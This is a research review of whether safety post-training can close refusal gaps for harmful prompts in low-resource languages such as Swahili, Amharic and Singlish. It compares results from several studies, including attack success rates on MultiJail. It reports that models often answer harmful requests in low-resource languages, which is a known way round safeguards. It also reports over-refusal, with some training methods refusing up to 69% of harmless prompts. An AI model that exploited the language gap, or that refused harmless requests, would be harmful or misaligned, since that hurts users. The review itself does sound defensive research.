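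A single scale doesn't explain everything. A model can separate harmful from harmless prompts well in another language but along a different direction than in English, as Ifebi and colleagues' Swahili results suggest. Qwen also failed to refuse a quarter of the harmful prompts in low-resource languages after the classifier had flagged them and the system had strengthened the signal. Those failures arose later in the process, perhaps when the model wrote its answer.

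Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones along a direction common to many languages, yet the model still answers the harmful ones. Taken literally, the claim that shared representations are sufficient for transfer is contradicted by this finding. A defender could reply that those languages don't share enough with English, but if "enough" means whatever amount produces refusals, no result could contradict the claim.

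A testable version of the claim would set a threshold in advance. For example, the claim could be that a model refuses harmful prompts nearly as often as it does in English in any language where a classifier trained on English reaches an AUROC of 0.95 on closely matched prompts. French, Spanish, Mandarin and Arabic pass that threshold in Qwen, which refuses 81% to 86% of harmful prompts in those languages and 89.5% in English. These results fit the claim but don't confirm it, because Qwen's developers may have included some of these languages in their safety training.

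Llama's refusal rate of only 57.0% in Japanese looked like a possible counterexample, but that figure looks less certain now that Aziz and colleagues have had other models judge the same answers. The Japanese rate was 65.0% with Qwen3Guard as the judge and 95.3% with PolyGuard. The Korean rate rose from 50.5% to 95.6% with PolyGuard. If PolyGuard is right, Llama refuses about as often in Japanese and Korean as in English, and its apparent failure to act on harm in those languages is mostly an error in judging the answers.

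## How far post-training can make up for pretraining

The irreparability claim is based on an experiment by Shen and colleagues. They started from LLaMA-2-7B, a pretrained Meta model without chat or safety training, and tried to make it safe in five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu). They machine-translated HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences between answers, so that every language had the same examples. They first fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers, then tried reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to write answers that a separate reward model scores more highly.

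The harmful rate again covers only on-topic answers, and the following rate is the share of answers that are on topic.

| Average over five languages, % | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Following, high-resource | Following, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 77.4 | 80.4 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 57.4 | 70.6 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 66.0 | 78.0 | 33.8 | 23.6 |
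| Extra pretraining, then fine-tuning | 55.0 | 68.2 | 40.0 | 29.8 |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 | 90.8 | 36.8 |

Fine-tuning lowered the rate of harmful responses by 20 points in the high-resource languages and by about 10 in the low-resource ones, but reinforcement learning then undid much of this improvement. Shen and colleagues report improvements for the high-resource languages that are three points larger than these averages imply, apparently because they subtracted the high-resource results from the low-resource starting rate.

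### What the experiment showed about pretraining

Shen and colleagues concluded, mostly by elimination, that the safety gap between high- and low-resource languages "possibly" originates in the scarcity of low-resource text during pretraining. The pretrained model was about equally harmful in both groups, so the gap appeared only during safety training. Every language had the same safety data, so a shortage of it couldn't explain the gap. Training on Kamba alone didn't help even in Kamba, where the rate of harmful responses went from 74% to 75%.

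Shen and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining directly only once, using ALMA, a version of LLaMA-2 with further pretraining on multilingual data. After the same fine-tuning, ALMA's harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than LLaMA-2's in both high-resource and low-resource languages, so the gap between the two groups stayed at 13.2 points. If too little low-resource text had caused the gap, adding more should have narrowed it. But Shen and colleagues don't list the languages in ALMA's extra data, so it may have contained little or no Hausa or Igbo.

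The experiment's reliance on machine translation is a serious weakness. The same model, NLLB-1.3B, translated the training data and test prompts from English, then translated the answers back for grading. Errors at any of these steps would mostly affect the low-resource languages. *MPO* later compared training data from three sizes of NLLB, including this one, and found that the results of ordinary safety training varied considerably with the translator.

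The reward model was also too weak for reinforcement learning to be a fair test. It picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but 49.4% in low-resource ones, about the same as guessing. In Hausa or Urdu, the main model was therefore learning from nearly random scores. LLaMA-2 may have understood too little of these languages to learn the preferences, or the translations may have lost the difference between the good and bad answers.

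The averages also hide large differences between languages. Fine-tuning lowered the harmful rate by 20 points in Hausa, from 89% to 69%, but by only 8 in French and 1 in Kamba. English improved most, by 34 points, and without it the average reduction for high-resource languages falls from 20 points to 16.5. Some of this variation is probably noise, because the harmful rate counts only on-topic answers. With 100 prompts per language, for example, the five low-resource languages would together provide only about 140 such answers after fine-tuning, so their average could easily move by several points by chance.

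Fine-tuning on English alone cut the rate of harmful responses in English from 86% to 43%. In the other four high-resource languages, the rate fell by an average of only 4 points, and in French it rose. English safety training hardly transferred to any language in this experiment, so the results can't show that pretraining decides which languages benefit.

Results from Meta's own chat model suggest that Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning was weak. Starting from the same pretrained model, Meta's post-training lowered the harmful rate in low-resource languages by 23 points, more than twice as much as their fine-tuning did. In Hausa it lowered the rate by 40 points, about as much as in Portuguese. Post-training made the model more willing to refuse in Hausa, but it didn't teach the model to hold a conversation in the language. Only 37% of the chat model's answers in low-resource languages were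 on topic, compared with 91% in high-resource ones.

### Recognizing harm, refusing and writing coherently

To handle a harmful Swahili prompt well, a model has to recognize the harm, decide to refuse and write a coherent refusal in Swahili. A method can supply one of these abilities without the others. In *English as Defense Proxy*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which is missing by changing the language of the prompt and the language of the answer separately. They added an instruction to prompts from MultiJail, such as "Please answer in Javanese" to an English prompt or "Please answer in English" to a Javanese one. The low-resource languages were Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

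| Unsafe answers in low-resource languages, % | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer both in the low-resource language | 18.8 | 28.0 |
| English prompt, answer in the low-resource language | 13.0 | 27.1 |
| Prompt in the low-resource language, English answer | 2.9 | 4.1 |

Putting the prompt in English helped only a little, although both models understand English well. Asking for an English answer to a request in Swahili, Bengali or Javanese removed about 85% of the unsafe answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recognize the harm but haven't learned to refuse in these languages.

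The experiment supports that conclusion only for easier cases. It includes only prompts for which the model used the requested language in all three conditions, which probably excludes many of the prompts the model understood worst. The grader, Llama Guard, checks whether an answer is unsafe, so a model that misread a Swahili prompt and replied with something irrelevant in English would pass. MultiJail's prompts are also mostly explicitly harmful, whereas the evidence that models miss harm in low-resource languages comes mainly from prompts that closely resemble harmless ones.

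### Training on target-language prompts

The most direct remedy is to include the language in the safety training. *MPO* does this with only 700 pairs of answers. It uses 100 English prompts, each with a safe and an unsafe answer, and machine translations of them into six languages. The table compares MPO with DPO on the same data. The attack success rate in the table also counts irrelevant answers as failures.

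| MultiJail attack success rate, % | Bengali, before | Bengali, DPO | Bengali, *MPO* | Swahili, before | Swahili, DPO | Swahili, *MPO* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.5 | 22.9 | 12.4 | 37.8 | 37.1 | 10.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20.3 | 23.8 | 16.5 | 14.6 | 13.3 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0 | 69.8 | 53.7 | 98.1 | 98.7 | 92.4 |

With the same training data, DPO removed almost none of Llama's failures in Swahili, while *MPO* removed 71%. A researcher who had tried only DPO might have concluded that post-training can't fix Swahili in Llama. English also seems to contribute something beyond a general push toward safer answers. Replacing each prompt's English reward gap with the average English gap produced only limited gains. Much larger fixed values improved safety further but badly damaged the model's general abilities.

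Qwen's Swahili hardly improved, even in the best of several versions tried. That version used Chinese, Qwen's other dominant language, as the anchor; with English as the anchor, the Swahili failure rate was 98.7%. *MPO* attributes the poor result to Qwen's weak grasp of Swahili and Bengali, in which it often gives answers unrelated to the question. Bu and colleagues' result supports this. They trained Qwen with the same method, and its Swahili failure rate was only 0.3% when irrelevant answers didn't count as failures. The remaining failures are therefore probably mostly nonsensical answers, which 100 translated refusals can't be expected to fix.

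Post-training may still be able to repair Qwen's Swahili. Self-distillation, which used no Swahili data, raised the share of safe and usable Swahili answers in the same model from about 1% to 66.7%. Oppong and colleagues had found almost no overlap between Qwen2.5's English and Swahili harmfulness directions at one middle layer. If that measurement reflects the whole model, the self-distillation result nearly disproves the claim that post-training can't repair the problem. The result isn't conclusive because nobody has measured the two directions before and after the training, and Qwen may already have had a usable link between them at another layer.

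Zhang and colleagues use the target language only in the answers. Each training example has a harmful prompt in English, an instruction to answer in a language such as Swahili, and a standard refusal in that language. They paired 50 English prompts with refusals in ten languages to make 500 examples, then tested the models on MultiJail prompts in those languages. The table compares this method with translating both the prompts and the refusals, and with simply telling the model to think and answer in English. Exam accuracy is the average over five languages other than English.

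| | Llama-3-8B, unsafe in low-resource languages (%) | Llama-3-8B, exam accuracy (%) | DeepSeek-7B, unsafe in low-resource languages (%) | DeepSeek-7B, exam accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25.1 | 47.0 | 29.7 | 31.6 |
| Told to think and answer in English | 5.4 | not tested | 12.4 | not tested |
| Translated prompts and refusals | 2.0 | 25.2 | 4.0 | 30.0 |
| English prompts, translated refusals | 0.1 | 44.2 | 1.0 | 30.6 |

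During this training, the models saw refusals in Swahili but no harmful Swahili prompts, so to refuse selectively they had to rely on what they already understood. With translated prompts, Llama became nearly as safe, but its exam accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop in usefulness to models learning to refuse whatever the input. They also found that training with English prompts changed the weights less, which may explain why the model kept more of its other abilities.

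However, all 500 examples are refusals, and training only on refusals can also make a model refuse harmless prompts. The exam results show that Llama still answers ordinary questions after training on English prompts, but they don't show whether it refuses a harmless Swahili question about medicines or weapons.

### Singlish, a language close to English

*Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) shows how much harmless prompts matter in safety training for Singlish, a creole spoken in Singapore that draws on English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The researchers started from SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 adapted to Southeast Asian languages. They collected Singlish posts from Singaporean web forums, turned them into prompts and had GPT-4o write refusals for the toxic ones. They trained on 25,000 examples and tested on another 25,000. Half the training examples were harmless, except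 for methods that could use only toxic prompts.

| Singlish prompts, % | Toxic answers to toxic prompts | Toxic prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.5 | 9.3 | 0.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 9.8 | 98.5 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO | 8.7 | 99.6 | 1.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO on toxic prompts only | 8.4 | 99.3 | 30.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO on toxic prompts only | 8.1 | 99.4 | 24.0 |
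| DPO on toxic prompts only | 7.4 | 92.7 | 69.4 |

The last four methods would score about equally on a test with only toxic prompts, yet one of them refuses 1% of harmless prompts and another 69%. The harmless examples account for the difference between the two versions of KTO, which are otherwise the same. The multilingual experiments mostly test only harmful prompts, so some of their near-perfect results could hide a lot of over-refusal.

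Lim and colleagues report a 99% reduction in toxicity in their abstract, but the share of answers that were toxic fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%. The 99% figure fits the share of toxic prompts that the model failed to refuse, which fell from 90.7% to 0.4%. If the model refuses 99.6% of toxic prompts and 8.7% of its answers are toxic, nearly all the answers classified as toxic must also count as refusals. The toxicity classifier may be reacting to refusals that repeat the offensive words.

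Post-training can therefore almost completely close a safety gap in a language variety that the model already understands. The training used 25,000 examples of real Singlish text, about 36 times the number of answer pairs in *MPO*, and lowered average scores on general benchmarks by 2.9%. It also reduced toxic answers on ToxiGen, an English test, from 19.5% to 5.9%. But Singlish shares much of its vocabulary with English, and Llama 3's pretraining data probably included plenty of it, so the study provides little evidence about whether the same training would work in Amharic.

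### Editing the weights directly

*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* changes weights by a calculation instead of gradual training. It takes neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts and computes a change in their input weights, Δ*W*, that makes harmful prompts in other languages activate them as the English versions do. The change minimizes

‖*X*(harmful) Δ*W* − *D*‖² + γ‖*X*(harmless) Δ*W*‖² + λ‖Δ*W*‖²

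Each row of *X* is the hidden state of one prompt, and *D* is the difference between the activity that English prompts produce and what prompts in the other language produce now. The first term is small when the edit closes this difference. The second keeps the response to harmless prompts the same, and the third keeps the edit small. A constraint also limits the edit to a few independent directions.

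The formula shows why the method needs an existing distinction between harmful and harmless prompts. Take a single neuron, one harmful prompt and one harmless prompt, with hidden states of length 1 and a cosine *c* between them. The smallest edit that raises the neuron's response to the harmful prompt by 1 and leaves its response to the harmless one unchanged has length

1 / √(1 − *c*²)

This is 1 if *c* is zero, 2.3 if *c* is 0.9 and 7.1 if *c* is 0.99. If the two states point in exactly the same direction, no such edit exists. The third term penalizes large edits, so the method will correct less in a language where the model represents harmful and harmless prompts similarly.

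Across the four models in the table below, the edit removed 46% to 81% of the unsafe answers in Japanese but only 20% to 41% in Bengali.

| Unsafe answers to 313 harmful Bengali prompts | Before | Weight edit | *MPO* | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 179 | 144 | 152 | 96 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 110 | 65 | 91 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 157 | 112 | 67 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98 | 60 | 25 | 11 |

In Hebrew, the edit reduced unsafe answers by half or more in the two Qwen models but slightly increased them in the two Llama models. In Bengali, combining the edit with *MPO* worked better than either method alone, so they seem to fix partly different problems.

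The edit needs no gradual training and only a small number of example prompts. Accuracy on a multilingual exam stayed within one percentage point of its starting value in three of these models, and fell from 47.2% to 44.9% in Qwen2.5-3B. The edit counts as post-training, but the results don't show whether it transfers to a held-out language, because the examples used to compute it covered all eight test languages. They also don't show whether the Bengali refusals were coherent, because the grader flagged only unsafe answers. If the edit strengthens an existing harm signal, it serves much the same purpose as Aziz and colleagues' recalibrated classifier.

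### Changing what the model knows about the language

None of these methods teaches a model much Swahili. *AlignX* (2025) tries to improve the model's general ability in other languages before teaching it to follow instructions. The model first trains further on pairs of translated sentences, with two added objectives that help bring the hidden states of different languages closer together. It then learns from instructions and answers in many languages. Plots of Llama 3's hidden states suggest that the first stage brings the languages closer together than instruction training alone does. GPT-4o also graded the resulting model's answers as more grammatical and more often in the right language.

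Qwen lacks these abilities in Swahili, so this kind of training might turn its nonsense into usable answers. Better grammar could also make a model more dangerous if its refusals don't improve at the same time, because an attacker can't use an incoherent answer but may find usable instructions in a fluent one.

*AlignX* describes its first stage as continued pretraining, so its success wouldn't be clear evidence against the claim that post-training can't repair gaps left by pretraining. Whether a stage counts as pretraining, though, depends more on how much text it uses than on what it is called. Bu and colleagues' consistency loss also brings translations closer together, and because it uses fewer than 3,000 prompts, it is clearly post-training.

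Continued pretraining on ordinary text is the most obvious way to supply missing knowledge of a language, but it takes far more computation than safety training. If an average answer has 300 tokens, the 700 pairs of answers in *MPO* contain about 420,000 tokens. A billion tokens of Swahili is more than 2,000 times as much text, and the computation needed rises roughly in proportion. For many languages that much text doesn't exist, and repeating a small collection has diminishing returns.

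Adapting a model to new languages can weaken its existing safety training. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), as described by Lemofouet and colleagues, found that fine-tuning safe models on new languages made them less safe even when the data were harmless. Lim and colleagues' Singlish study contains a possible example. SEA-Lion refused 9.3% of toxic Singlish prompts, while an ordinary Llama 3 model refused 15.6%. SEA-Lion was adapted to Southeast Asian languages but had no explicit safety training, so the adaptation may have weakened Llama's refusals, or the two models may simply have had different instruction training. Either way, a developer who adds a language probably has to repeat the safety training afterward.

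Replacing the tokenizer is an even larger change. A tokenizer built with more Amharic text would split Amharic words into fewer pieces, but the new pieces would have no learned vectors. The model would have to see them in many contexts before it could use them, which also requires continued pretraining. The benefit is uncertain, because in von Rad and colleagues' bilingual models a worse tokenizer only delayed alignment between English and German.

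Another approach combines two models. Lemofouet and colleagues report that Shin and Hwang (2026) took a model with good safety training in a high-resource language, identified the layers that matter most for safety, and copied them into a second model that was better at a low-resource language. This made the second model safer on MultiJail without any new training, and it kept its scores on general tests. The method still depends on pretraining, because the copied layers supply the refusals but the second model must already be good at the low-resource language.

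Newer models aren't reliably safer either, at least among small ones. The weight-editing paper tested the 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. Qwen2 gave unsafe answers to 187 of the 313 Bengali prompts, and Qwen2.5 to 182. In Hebrew the number rose from 83 to 118, and in English from 36 to 60. The gap between English and Bengali narrowed mainly because the newer model was less safe in English. Larger and more recent models may behave differently.

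### Translating the prompt into English

Translation avoids the problem by letting the model work in English. The simplest version is to instruct the model to think and answer in English, which cut unsafe answers in low-resource languages from 25.1% to 5.4% in Llama-3-8B and from 29.7% to 12.4% in DeepSeek-7B. This requires no training, but a Swahili speaker who can't read English can't use the answer. A full system would translate the prompt into English and the model's answer back into the user's language, which would make every request slower and more expensive.

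How good does the translation have to be? In Aziz and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92.7% of harmful prompts in English, 38.6% in Swahili and 9.8% in Amharic. Suppose the model refuses a translated prompt as often as an English one when the translation preserves the harm, and never refuses when it doesn't. The share refused is then

refusal rate after translation = share of prompts whose harm survives translation × 92.7%

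If translation preserves the harmful meaning of 80% of harmful Swahili prompts, the model refuses 74% of all the harmful Swahili prompts, almost twice as many as without translation. Translation only has to preserve that meaning in 42% of Swahili prompts and 11% of Amharic prompts to increase refusals. Even a mediocre translator could therefore improve safety in the model's weakest languages, though its mistakes would also spoil many answers to harmless questions.

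Research on filters supports the same conclusion. Bell and colleagues (2025) compared filters that translate a text into English before classifying it as toxic with filters that classify it directly. According to a summary by Lemofouet and colleagues, translating first worked better for most low-resource languages. The main risk is that toxic meaning gets lost in translation, because slang, insults and coded terms often have no close English equivalent and a translator may replace them with something milder. Ge and colleagues (2025), also cited by Lemofouet and colleagues, designed a translation method for Singlish intended to preserve toxicity.

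Translation, which is separate from post-training, still requires Amharic text to train the translator, though not the chatbot. This can be an advantage, because one good translator can serve many chatbots, while every chatbot that works directly in Amharic has to learn it separately.

Translation and English-anchored training don't help when a model's English behavior is missing or wrong. Inuwa-Dutse (2025) tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B in Hausa and found that it presented toxic local products as safe for people. If a model has never learned in any language that a product is poisonous, even a perfect translation of the question wouldn't help, and the developer would need people who know the product to supply the information.
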